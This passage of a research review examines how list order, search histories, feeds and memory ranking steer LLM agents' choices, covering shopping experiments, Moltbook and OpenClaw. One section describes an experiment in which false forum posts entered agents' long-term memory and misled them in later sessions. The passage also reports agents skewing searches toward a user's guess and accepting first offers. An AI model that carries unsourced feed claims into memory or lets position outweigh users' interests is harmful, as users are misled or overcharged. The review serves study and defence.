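| Qwen3-Next | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 21.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | None detected |

GPT-5.6 Luna mostly stopped finding the opposing documents. It included the name the user had guessed in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user made no guess. The search tool matched keywords, so it returned documents that contained that name. Luna may have preferred evidence for the guess, or it may only have repeated the user's words. Either way, the slant in its queries led the ranker to return one-sided results. A search tool that matched meaning might have returned less slanted ones.

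Qwen3-Next still retrieved most of the opposing evidence but opened it much less often. GLM-5 retrieved and opened this evidence almost as often as before but still became less accurate. Better search results could help Luna but would do little for GLM-5.

Agents can benefit from taking a user's guess seriously. Correct guesses significantly improved accuracy for seven of the nine models, and by 30.5 points for Luna. The harm from wrong guesses also varies between set-ups. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that a wrong hint made agents running on Qwen3.5 and Nemotron name the suggested answer more often, by 8 and 18 points respectively. But accuracy fell only from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5, and it rose from 13% to 19% for Nemotron. In a separate test with different questions and settings, Nemotron never named the wrong suggestion in 25 attempts, but it gave no answer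 that the software could read in 68% of them.

### Dead ends

An agent's search history can keep it following a wrong lead. Xiao and Yu tested this with questions that take several steps to answer, such as which organisation the curator of the fictional Norwick Trials founded. One chain of documents leads from the event to its curator, Dagny Hollman, and then to the right answer, Cobalt Laboratories. Another starts from the event's organising committee and leads to an unrelated company.

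Before the agent started, the researchers put up to ten searches along the second chain, and their results, in its context. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own. The researchers counted a change of strategy if at least one of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents from the useful chain, whether or not its final answer was correct.

The researchers also tested a neutral history with the same structure and nearly the same length, because a long history might distract a model regardless of its content. Qwen3-Next changed strategy in 100% of trials with no history, 87% with the neutral history, and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Length and clutter therefore account for 13 percentage points of the drop, and the content of the failed searches accounts for the other 63.5. Much of the decline appeared after only two dead-end steps.

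Qwen3-Next was an extreme case. Compared with the neutral history, the dead-end history reduced changes of strategy by 3.6 to 17.4 points for seven other models and had no effect on MiniMax M2.5. Claude Fable 5 was left out because its safety system blocked the made-up search histories.

The experiment borrows from research on sunk costs, which suggests that people persist more with a failing course of action when they are personally responsible for it. The agents showed no sign of this, since describing the earlier work as a previous assistant's notes rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference for any model. Starting a new agent may therefore not help if it inherits the old one's search notes.

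In a further exploratory test, the ranker created the dead end. The agents began with no history, and the search tool favoured the useless chain for the first five searches, then returned to normal. Claude Opus 5 reached a normal search in 99.5% of trials and changed strategy in 85% of those. Qwen3-Next reached one in only 25 of 200 trials, but changed strategy in 24 of them. In most of its other trials, it finished before the ranking returned to normal.

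## Position in a list of options

If a user asks an agent for a good stapler without specifying price, brand or size, several staplers would meet the request. The agent has to choose among them, and its choice may depend on where each one appears on the page.

Most of the evidence comes from shopping agents. Products have prices, so researchers can work out how much more an agent will pay for a product because of its place in the list.

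### The ACES shop

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces a mock online shop called ACES. The agent gets a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, each with its title, price, rating and number of reviews. It has no further pages to open and puts one product in the cart. The prompt asks for a good product of a given type for a typical person, with no other requirements.

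The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the products, changed prices, ratings and review counts by random amounts, and assigned "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and low-stock badges at random. Better products were no more likely than others to land in the top row, so any consistent advantage of that row comes from the position itself. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all without extended reasoning.

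They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which economists use to infer from a series of choices how much each feature of an option counts. The model gives every product on the page a score, called its utility:

utility = row + column + badges + b₁ × ln(price) + b₂ × rating + b₃ × ln(reviews) + product + chance

- The row and column terms are the advantage of a position over the bottom row and the fourth column, which count as zero.
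- The badge terms are the effect of each badge the product carries.
- The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ show how strongly the agent responds to price, rating and number of reviews. Taking the logarithm (ln) of the price makes a 10% increase count the same for a cheap product as for an expensive one.
- The product term covers whatever else makes that product attractive, such as its brand or picture.
- The chance term covers variation that the other terms don't explain.

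If V is a product's utility without the chance term, the probability that the agent chooses it is e^V divided by the sum of e^V for all eight products. Some of the estimates were:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| "Sponsored" badge | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| ln(price) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |

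### What the top row is worth

For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224 to its utility, while multiplying its price by some factor subtracts 1.623 times the natural logarithm of that factor. The two effects cancel out when the price is multiplied by e^(1.224 / 1.623), or about 2.1. A stapler would do as well at about $42 in the top row as at $20 in the bottom row. The same calculation gives a price increase of 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

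The doubling is an extrapolation. Allouah and colleagues changed prices by random factors that were mostly much smaller, and only about one price in 100 at least doubled. The estimate shows that position had a large effect compared with ordinary price differences, but an agent might behave differently if a real shop doubled a price.

The badges test the prediction that a rank label matters by itself. Researchers assigned the "Overall Pick" badge at random. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the badge raised that rate to 24% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This supports the prediction, although the badge marks one item, while a heading such as "top issues" describes a whole list.

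### No universal best position

The positions that led to more purchases differed among the three models. The estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, each position would get the following share of an agent's purchases. An even split would give each position 12.5%.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top row | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
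| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom row | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, top row | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom row | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top row | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom row | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

The top left corner is by far the best place for selling to GPT-4.1, but only a middling one for the other two models.

Preferences can also change when a developer updates a model. While Allouah and colleagues were writing, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The top-row coefficient went from −0.071 to 0.586, so the top row's share of purchases among identical products would rise from 48% to 64%. The most popular office lamp and toilet paper also changed, although the shop's products were the same. The official version's top-row coefficient later rose from 0.344 in August 2025 to 0.659 in late September,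 which raises the price value of the top row from 17% to 40%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed over the same weeks.

Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain ranked list of data to check whether the effects came from how models process screenshots. A poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, shows part of one such list. The eighth entry is a Colgate toothpaste at $12.96, with a rating of 4.7, 47,933 reviews and a field that marks it as the overall pick.

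The order of products still affected agents' choices when they received tidy data instead of a web page, so software developers shouldn't expect that format to remove the effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from eighth place to first multiplied the odds of choosing it by 7.5, and its preference fell steadily down the list. GPT-4.1 favoured first place, with smaller peaks at third and fifth. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third, but its pattern is less certain because it had only a fifth as many trials as the others.

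### Is a high rank a reason to choose something?

Shops often sort products by relevance, sales or ratings, so a high position is some evidence that a product is good. An agent that learned this in training would favour the top of the page even after an experimenter had shuffled the products. Random assignment shows that position caused the choices, but because the agents weren't told the order was random, we can't tell whether they used position as a clue to quality or just favoured one part of the page.

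How much more an agent will pay for an item because of its position is a better test of its judgment than how often it picks that position. Suppose two products look equal and cost the same, the better one is worth $2 more to the buyer, and the shop puts the better one first 51% of the time. A careful buyer should pick the first one every time. But the first position is worth only 0.51 × $2 − 0.49 × $2, or 4 cents, so the buyer should switch if the second product is 5 cents cheaper.

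By that test, the ACES results look more like bias than inference. Position would have to be a very informative clue to justify paying twice as much for a product whose rating and reviews are already on the page. An agent that treated rank as a sign of quality should also favor each position slightly less than the one above it. Claude Sonnet 4's choices from the data list fit this pattern, but GPT-4.1's and Gemini's don't. Telling the agents to ignore position also left much of the effect in place.

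Paid placement makes rank a less reliable clue. All three models were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" badge, which suggests they discounted advertising. But advertisers usually buy a prominent position as well. If a product with a 10% chance of being chosen moved from the bottom row to the top and gained the badge, the estimates imply that its chance would rise to 25% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the first two models, the gain from the higher position would be much larger than the small penalty for the badge.

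*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a shopping platform that learns how to rank products and sellers that learn how to bid and write descriptions. When the platform and sellers both pursued profit, the value that buyers got from their purchases, minus the price, fell by 37%. The simulated buyer is a formula, not a language model. Affonso gave it bonuses for products in the top three places, in first place and in last place, with sizes drawn from ACES and other work. The result shows what might happen if agents had these preferences, but it adds no evidence that they do. A single set of bonuses also fits poorly with the differences between models that Allouah and colleagues found.

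### Identical products and hard comparisons

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured more directly how much first place is worth. Models chose between two products that differed only in price, and one price was raised in steps of a few percent. At equal prices, every model almost always chose the product listed first. But for the models that responded to price, first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, which hardly responded to price.

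Most of the trials also added a sales line to a product's description, such as "Only a few left in stock". GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of these trials, and in about 65% when the line had little effect. The line about stock also had more effect when its product came first, where it could offset a price increase of 6.1%, compared with 0.9% when its product came second.

Buecheler and colleagues point out that averages can hide position bias completely. If an experimenter shows each of two products first half the time, a model that always picks the first option will choose each product 50% of the time, which looks like indifference. A developer testing an agent's preferences needs to report the results for each order separately.

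The 3.2% figure is far from the doubling that ACES implied for Claude Sonnet 4. The main reason is probably how easy the options were to compare. In another test by Allouah and colleagues, eight listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it in 99.5% of trials, so position had almost no effect. When the only difference was a rating 0.1 points higher, it missed the better listing in 28.7% of trials. Position had much more influence in the main experiment, where the agent had to weigh different brands, prices and ratings against one another.

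Complaints about an app are more like the mixed products than the identical listings, because the agent has no common scale for deciding how many dark-mode failures equal one double charge. Position may therefore matter more for choosing tasks than the small values for identical products suggest, though none of these experiments tested that.

### When the agent views options one at a time

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models two product pages in separate browser tabs and asked them to buy one product. In the first set of pairs, the products could differ in rating and price. The researchers then chose pairs with the same rating, and finally also made the prices the same. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely a model was to choose the product it viewed first. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

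| Model | Ratings and prices differ | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7* | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.7 | −6.2* | −13.6* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3* | −23.5* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5* | −47.4* |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8* | 92.0* | 92.7* |

With ratings matched, 12 of the 17 models significantly favoured the product they viewed second, and only GPT-4.1 Nano significantly favoured the first. Order affected most models' choices more when ratings no longer distinguished the products, as one would expect if position decides the choice when the user's request and the products' differences do not. GPT-5 was an exception, since its preference for the first product disappeared.

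Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the top row in ACES but the second product here, so it has no general preference for whatever comes first. It may have favoured the second product because that product's page was the most recent text in its context, or because it could add that product to the cart without going back.

Cherep and colleagues also gave the first set of pairs to 30 people. Viewing order changed their choices by 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The participants didn't see the matched pairs, where order affected many of the models most, so the study doesn't show how people would behave when the options are that close.

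### Newer models

More capable models seem less likely to choose an option just because of its position. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. Each model made every choice twice, with the hotels in opposite orders. The paper also used a logit model whose constant term captures any general preference for the first option.

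Five small or older models (Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B) chose the first hotel in 88% to 100% of cases, so the order of the list determines nearly all their bookings. The other 23 models responded to the hotels themselves, but they may still have position bias. Kireyev counted a model as responsive if it chose the first option between 15% and 85% of the time, and one responsive model chose it in 80.7% of cases.

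*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) also measures a position effect, using five hotels that the experimenters had already selected. It notes that the result leaves out the compounded effect of earlier retrieval and ranking. ACES leaves this out too, because all eight products are always on the page.

### The first offer

Some options arrive one after another. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay for one of them.

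The researchers first listed three identical businesses in different orders in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the third business in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches.

The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect. Agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and market. Even GPT-4.1, which accepted later offers most often, took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13%. In some conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o always took the first offer.

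Bansal and colleagues told the agents to find the lowest price that met all the customer's requirements, which an agent can't do without comparing offers. In other settings, accepting a good early offer can be sensible, because waiting takes time and a better one may never come.

Giving the agents more options made the outcomes worse. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a longer list led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose poor offers sometimes arrived first. They didn't test this explanation separately, and most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they could see.

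If agents keep accepting the first offer, a business may gain more by replying faster than by improving its service or cutting its prices. An agent that takes the first reasonable task it receives would give the same advantage to whichever system reports problems fastest.

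## Feeds and memories that supply an agent's next task

Unlike a shopping agent told to buy a stapler, an agent left running with a broad instruction to look after an app has to find its own work in a feed, an inbox or its own notes. This is the closest counterpart to agenda-setting, because the list of items it finds there can affect which job it takes on as well as how it does it.

### How a running assistant finds work

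OpenClaw is free software that keeps a language model running as a personal assistant, with access to files, messages and the web. A timer wakes the model at regular intervals, in what the software calls a heartbeat. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, describe how this works. Applied to the agent that looks after an app, the cycle goes as follows:

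1. The timer fires, and the software builds the context from instruction files, a long-term memory file and the conversation so far.
2. The agent follows a standing list of checks, such as "read the complaints", and fetches the first page of a feed or inbox.
3. It decides whether anything needs doing. If nothing does, it returns a fixed code, and by default the user sees no message at all.
4. If something does, it acts. It may also write notes to a memory file, and when the conversation gets too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary.
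5. A later session loads those notes or searches them.

Conventional ranking happens at the second step, where the sort order and page length determine what the agent sees. The fourth step also filters items, because a note or summary includes only some of them. A search of the notes at the fifth step then ranks what is left, so it can't find the double charge if the notes omit it.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) includes the full routine given to 13 OpenClaw agents. Every 20 minutes, each agent answered replies to its own posts, requested the 25 newest posts on a social network and followed the instruction "Find 3 posts that interest you." It then commented on those three, upvoted whatever it found interesting, wrote a post if it had something to say, and recorded the time of its visit. The routine did not specify which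 subjects should interest the agent.

### Moltbook and its feeds

The network was Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, while people can only watch. Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The forum was still running late in the year. By June it had about 2.9 million registered agents, but only about 207,000 had a verified human owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), revised in October, covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

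Moltbook can sort posts by New, Top or Hot, and moderators can pin posts. A Hot ranking combines votes with age. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) adapts Reddit's version for a simulated forum. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the formula is:

score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + posting time in seconds / 800

A post's score rises by one point if it has ten times as many net votes or appears 800 seconds (about 13 minutes) later. A post with 100 net votes therefore ties with a post that has one net vote but appeared about 27 minutes later. In the simulation, each comment also adds an upvote, and the software adds random noise to the scores so that the agents don't all crowd onto the same post. Moltbook's own formula may weigh age and votes differently, but any ranking of this kind makes a post's visibility depend on how earlier readers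 reacted to it.

On Moltbook, the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, according to an analysis cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). An agent that sorts its feed by Top will mostly see posts from that group.

Sorting by New ignores votes but still affects which posts an agent sees. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) uses a dataset with about 2.4 million posts from 27 January to 30 March, an average of roughly 26 a minute. At that rate, the 25 newest posts cover about the last minute. An agent that wakes every 20 minutes and reads those 25 would see about 5% of what other agents had posted since its last visit, and which 5% it saw would depend on exactly when it woke.

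### What agents on Moltbook took up

Li, Han and Zhang tested whether the algorithms that recommend films and products to people can predict which communities an agent will join. They trained nine methods on nine weeks of activity, then used each one to predict which communities agents would join in the tenth week. An agent joined a community when it first posted or commented there. The table shows recall for some of these methods and for a separate test based on agents' public descriptions. Recall is the share of an agent's new communities that appeared among ten predictions, averaged over agents.

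| Basis for the guesses | Recall |
|---|---|
| Communities that tend to share members with the agent's current ones | 2.36% |
| The most active communities overall | 2.32% |
| A learned profile of the agent | 1.53% |
| What similar agents joined | 1.52% |
| Similarity to the agent's own past posts | 0.56% |
| Similarity to the agent's public description | 0.11% |

Predicting that an agent would choose the most active communities worked about as well as any other method. Methods that tried to learn each agent's preferences did worse, even for agents with at least 100 recorded actions. Weighting activity by the votes it had received more than doubled the popularity method's recall, to 5.3%. Predictions for four weeks ahead were no worse than predictions for one week ahead, whereas predictions for human users usually get worse over time as their tastes change.

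These results are consistent with agents taking up whatever the platform shows them. Active communities supply more of the posts in a general feed, so an agent that picked posts from it at random would mostly end up in active communities. But Moltbook doesn't log which posts each agent saw, so Li, Han and Zhang couldn't separate exposure from preference. Their test also left out communities an agent had already joined, where a steady interest would be easiest to see. Even with activity weighted by votes, the best method put a correct community among its ten guesses for only about one agent in ten, so most of the agents' choices remain unexplained.

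Owners' instructions may still matter despite the poor result for descriptions. The typical description was 33 characters long, and more than a third of active agents had none. The instructions owners write for their agents are in private files that the researchers couldn't see.

Wilson and colleagues did control those files. Each of their agents followed the same feed routine for about 400 sessions over a week, but the agents differed in personality, model or operating rules. The default agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, was active in eight communities. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed in the general community. Among the agents on Gemini, one with a personality built around explaining things reached nine communities, and a cautious one whose memory was empty at the start of every session reached 11.

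An owner's choice of model and instructions therefore seems to affect what an agent takes up, even when the rule for fetching posts stays the same, but each set-up had only one agent, so luck could account for some of the differences. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the agent without memory explored widely because it formed no habits, though the results are mixed. A cautious agent with memory was active in only four communities, which supports their explanation. But among agents with more freedom to act, the one with memory was active in eight communities and the one without memory in five.

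Commenting on a post also seems to have little lasting effect on what an agent writes about. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) compared the 20 posts each agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post the agent had commented on. Some moved slightly closer and others slightly further away, much like the changes measured against randomly chosen posts from the same day. Agents also did not move towards the subjects of their own most upvoted posts.

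Li, Li and Zhou think an agent's subject matter comes mainly from its model or its initial prompt. Their paper appeared in February, so it covers only Moltbook's first weeks. The result is evidence against a lasting change of agenda, but not against a brief one. An agent could comment every 20 minutes on whatever was in its feed and still write all its own posts about the same subject.

Any pattern on Moltbook is hard to interpret because owners choose the agents' models, write their instructions and can tell them exactly what to post. In February 2026, the security firm Wiz found an exposed database in which 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. A sudden interest in one topic among thousands of agents could therefore come from a few owners. None of these studies varied the order of the feed, so they don't show how much the ranking affected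 what agents took up.

### Moving the same posts up the feed

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) varied the feed order in a simulation of Twitter. They analysed 13,835 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, each with an assigned age, gender and level of education. In each of 20 rounds, an agent received 40 real posts, newest first, and could like, comment on or repost any of them, or follow the accounts that posted them. The researchers randomly assigned agents to an unchanged feed or to one of four feeds with added news posts.

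| Feed | News as a share of the agent's actions |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added at random positions | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added at random positions | 12.0% |
| Two news posts at random positions, with a celebrity shown as the author | 15.0% |
| Two news posts in first and third place | 40.8% |

The last feed contained the same two news posts as the second. Moving them to the top raised the news share by 33 percentage points, while adding two more news posts at random positions raised it by only 4.4. The agents received all 40 posts in a single input, so this order effect can't be due to posts the model never received.

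This result contrasts with Usman's scrolling experiment, in which the order of posts had no significant effect on a model's workplace decisions. Usman measured what a model decided after reading, while Li, Wertz and colleagues measured which posts it responded to. A large effect on responses and a small one on decisions would fit the prediction that order affects a model's attention more than its stance. But the two experiments used different models and different posts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

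The effect may be smaller on real work, for two reasons. First, Li, Wertz and colleagues told the agents to act naturally as Twitter users, and a model playing that part may copy people's habit of reacting to the top of a feed. Second, liking one post doesn't prevent an agent from liking another, whereas an agent that starts on dark mode has to leave the double charge for later. But having to choose only one item could also make a small preference for the top matter more.

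A direct test would give an agent a standing instruction and the same emails, tickets or bug reports in a new random order each time, and record which one it takes up first. Some reports would need to be clearly more serious than others, to show how large a difference in severity an agent overlooks because of position. Neither the simulation nor the Moltbook studies did this, so their results don't show how often reordering a complaint list would change which repair an agent makes that morning.

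### From the feed into memory

A feed can keep influencing an agent after the agent has stopped reading it, if some of its content gets into the agent's notes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied this on a private copy of Moltbook, using nine false posts and five OpenClaw agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each post recommended a software version with a known security flaw, promoted a risky financial product, or cited academic papers that don't exist. None of the posts contained instructions to the agent.

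In OpenClaw, background reading and conversation with the user share one session by default. The first experiment tested whether a post containing false information that an agent read in the background would affect its next answer to the user. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the post misled the agent with the "bold" personality in 61% of cases and the "skeptical" one in 17%. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the author's status. Giving the agents a web search tool made little difference, partly because they could choose not to use it.

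The next two experiments tested longer-lasting effects. In one, the researchers directed the agent to the false post during its background reading. In the other, the agent browsed a community where one post in 20 was false. The agent then did ordinary tasks, and the user ended the session with a weaker or stronger request to save notes. In a new session, the user asked for help with something related to the false post. The table shows how often the false content entered long-term memory and how often it misled the agent in the new session, without web search.

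| Request to save | Directed to the post: saved | Directed to the post: misled later | One post in 20: saved | One post in 20: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Instruction to review the whole session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

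Five agents and nine false posts give only 45 combinations, so small differences between rows mean little. The two experiments differ much more clearly, with false content reaching memory much less often from an ordinary feed than when the agent was directed to the post. It still reached memory from the feed in more than a quarter of cases when the user asked for a full review. Web search reduced the later effect in the last row from 75.6% to 42.2% when the agent was directed to the post, and from 17.8% to 11.1% when it browsed the feed.

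The 19 harmless posts may not explain the whole drop between the experiments. Agents in the second experiment also browsed freely, and the software could trim older material from their context before they saved anything. The rates cover only the false post, so they don't show whether agents preferred it to the other 19 or just saved much of what they read.

Nothing carried over unless the user asked the agent to save something. But OpenClaw doesn't display the background reading, so a user who asks the agent to save everything important may be thinking only of their own conversation. Once a claim is in the notes without its source, the agent may treat it as something it already knows.

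The experiment measured how agents handled tasks a user gave them, so it doesn't show that a feed changed which tasks they chose. But a feed could influence an agent's priorities by the same route. If the app agent reads a page of complaints about dark mode and writes "customers care most about dark mode", that note will be in its context the next time it runs, whatever the ranker returns that day.

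These figures come from a version of OpenClaw released in January 2026. Its developers later proposed removing from the session's history any heartbeats that found nothing to report, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that the risk remains as long as background reading and conversation share a context. They suggest, but didn't test, running heartbeats in a separate context, recording the source of each note, and showing users what the agent has read.

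### How an agent ranks its own memories

An agent with more notes than fit in its context has to choose which to read, so its memory becomes another ranker. Joon Sung Park and colleagues set out an early and influential method in *Generative Agents* (2023), which placed 25 language-model characters in a simulated town. Their software gave every memory three scores, put each on a scale from 0 to 1, and added them:

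retrieval score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by a fixed proportion for every hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. A language model rates the memory's importance when it is new, scoring routine events low and life-changing ones high. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, using embeddings. The highest-scoring memories that fit go into the context.

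Suppose the app agent starts up and searches its memory for what needs doing today. A note's recency score falls by 0.5% an hour, and there is room for only one of two notes.

| | Dark mode switches itself off | Card charged twice |
|---|---|---|
| Last retrieved | 2 hours ago | 14 days ago |
| Recency | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Importance | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Relevance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.99 | 1.59 |

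The agent gets the note about dark mode, even though it rated the double charge as far more important. On importance and relevance alone, the double charge would have scored higher, 1.40 to 1.00. Retrieving a memory also restarts its recency decay, so the next morning the dark-mode note will have a recency score of 0.89, while the double-charge note's will have fallen to 0.16. An early advantage can keep the agent retrieving the same task day after day without anyone judging it to be important.

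The ranking also depends on the query. If the agent asked about payment problems instead, relevance might change to 0.20 for dark mode and 0.90 for the double charge, and the double charge would rank higher, with a score of 1.89 against 1.49. But an agent that has forgotten the double charge has little reason to ask about payments.

Some current assistants don't score memories this way. OpenClaw loads one long-term file of selected knowledge at the start of each session and keeps daily notes in separate files. Most of the selection happens when a note is written to the long-term file. The user can ask the agent to save something, the agent can decide to save it, and in some configurations a language model checks for anything worth keeping before the software shortens a long conversation. Unlike in Park and colleagues' system, a note in that file doesn't count for less as it ages, so an outdated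 priority stays until the agent or its owner edits the file. Other systems search their notes much as they would search documents.

A developer can find out whether the feed or the memory is setting an agent's priorities by changing one at a time. If the agent still starts on dark mode after the developer balances the complaint list and leaves its notes unchanged, the notes are the likelier cause. If it starts on dark mode with its notes erased and the usual list, the list is enough to explain the choice.

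## Whether explicit instructions outweigh ranking

A developer who distrusts a ranker can try to overrule it with explicit instructions. For the agent that looks after an app, the developer could name the exact task, such as fixing any bug that charges a card twice, or tell the agent to ignore the order of the complaint list. The developer could also set a lasting objective, such as reducing the money customers lose to faults, and rely on the agent to keep to it through months of complaints about other things, such as dark mode.

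Researchers have tested all of these, but in separate experiments. The tests of lasting objectives used news stories, emails and past actions instead of ranked lists, so they provide only indirect evidence about ranking.

### Constraints that only one option meets

In the main ACES experiment, Allouah and colleagues asked for a good product and gave no other requirements. In a separate test they added one requirement, either a budget, a colour or a brand. Only one of the eight products on the page met it. For example, only one stapler was pink. The products changed places at random between trials. They ran 50 trials of each requirement in each of two product categories.

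The four models from OpenAI and Google made no errors, and all seven models always found the right brand. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the right colour in 13.5% of trials and the right budget option in 4.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 made errors only on colour, in 3.8% of trials. The agents had to read the colour from a screenshot, so those errors may be unrelated to position. A model that makes no errors in about 100 trials could still have a true error rate of up to 3%.

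The same models did worse when they had to infer what mattered. In one test, eight listings differed only in price, typically by about 30 cents, and the prompt didn't mention price. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest in 12.6% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 8.3%. Allouah and colleagues read the models' explanations for errors of this kind and found that some had dismissed a lower price as a display error or preferred the "standard" one.

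Instructions can most easily outweigh ranking when only one product meets the requirement, because position can then change the choice only if the agent disobeys. The shop also put the matching product on every page. If a ranker had left out the pink stapler, no instruction could have made the agent choose it from that page.

### Telling an agent to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues then returned to the open request for a good product and added "Do not be influenced by the position of the product." They also told the agent to judge only by title or description, price, ratings, number of reviews "and perhaps tags". In a third version, they also told the agent that the user was price sensitive.

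The table shows how much more a product in the top row could cost than one in the bottom row and be just as likely to sell. The percentages are calculated from the published September 2025 estimates in the same way as for the original prompt.

| | Original prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told the user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 105% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 75% | 7% |
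| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 23% | −3% |

Telling Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 to ignore position left most of the position effect in place. Allouah and colleagues report no statistically significant change in either model's position effects. That may understate the change for Claude, whose top-row estimate fell from 1.250 to 1.039. This drop is about three times the standard error of the difference if the two runs were independent.

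The sentence about price had a far larger effect, although it doesn't mention position, mostly by making price count for more. GPT-4.1's price weight grew almost sixfold, from −1.586 to −9.243, so a small saving could outweigh a better position. The position effect also shrank. At equal prices, being in the top row still multiplied a product's odds of a sale by about 1.8 for Claude and 1.9 for GPT-4.1, while Gemini switched to a slight preference for the bottom row.

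Every version that mentioned price sensitivity also told the agent to ignore position, so the experiment can't show whether the price sentence alone would work as well.

The results also depended on the page format. When the agents received a plain ranked list of data, the price sentence removed GPT-4.1's preference for first place. Its odds of choosing the first product over the eighth fell from 2.9:1 to about even. Claude Sonnet 4's odds fell only from 7.5:1 to 3.2:1.

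On the web page, the "Overall Pick" badge multiplied Claude's odds of choosing a product by 2.7 with the original prompt, but it had no effect once the agent was told that the user cared about price. A rank label may therefore matter mainly when the user hasn't said what to look for.

Emphasising price also made Claude give less weight to useful information. A rating 0.1 points higher multiplied Claude's odds of choosing a product by 1.63 without the price sentence, but by only 1.23 with it. A developer who tells the complaint agent to put financial losses first should expect it to give less weight to everything else, including faults that lock people out of their accounts without losing them money.

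### Warning an agent about the ranker

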